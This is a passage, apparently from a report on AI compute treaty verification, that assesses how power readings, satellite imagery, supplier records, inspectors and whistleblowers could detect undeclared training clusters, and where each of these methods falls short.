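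Power readings can't show what a computer is being used for, however. A climate simulation, like AI training, runs for weeks at high power. Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection raises false alarms. Smaller training runs may not stand out. Training BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of only 150 kilowatts. Satellite and infrared images can reveal large buildings and waste heat, but a developer could put a data centre underground or inside another kind of facility.

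Suppliers' records may also reveal an undeclared data centre, because a data centre needs specialised equipment besides its chips. A project that avoids GPUs usually has to buy more of everything. FPGA servers for the yardstick run would cost about 15 times as much as H100 servers, and auditors are more likely to notice the larger sum. But a determined government can forge documents, and its domestic suppliers may not answer to foreign auditors.

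Inspectors can visit any kind of site and check a building's design for hidden rooms during construction. But they need a reason to choose a site, and they have to recognise what they find there, even though a rack of CPUs with matrix units looks much like any other rack of servers.

Checks that rely on people may be the hardest to avoid with unusual hardware, because projects that use it need more staff, as iFlytek found with Ascend chips. Even projects that used mature hardware and software had many contributors, with 287 named in OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 1,254 in Google's Gemini report. Each additional person is another potential whistleblower. But a state may be able to choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues also expect AI systems to take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people who could report a violation.

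These methods are meant for projects with thousands of chips, and they would often miss a cluster near the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 H100s to be quite difficult to find. Forty-eight RTX 4090s would exceed the treaty's limit but draw only about 30 kilowatts, and one person could run them. But their combined 16-bit speed is only that of eight H100s, so they would take about a century to complete the yardstick run. Missing a few such clusters would matter little unless many owners linked their clusters or the computation needed for dangerous capabilities fell sharply.
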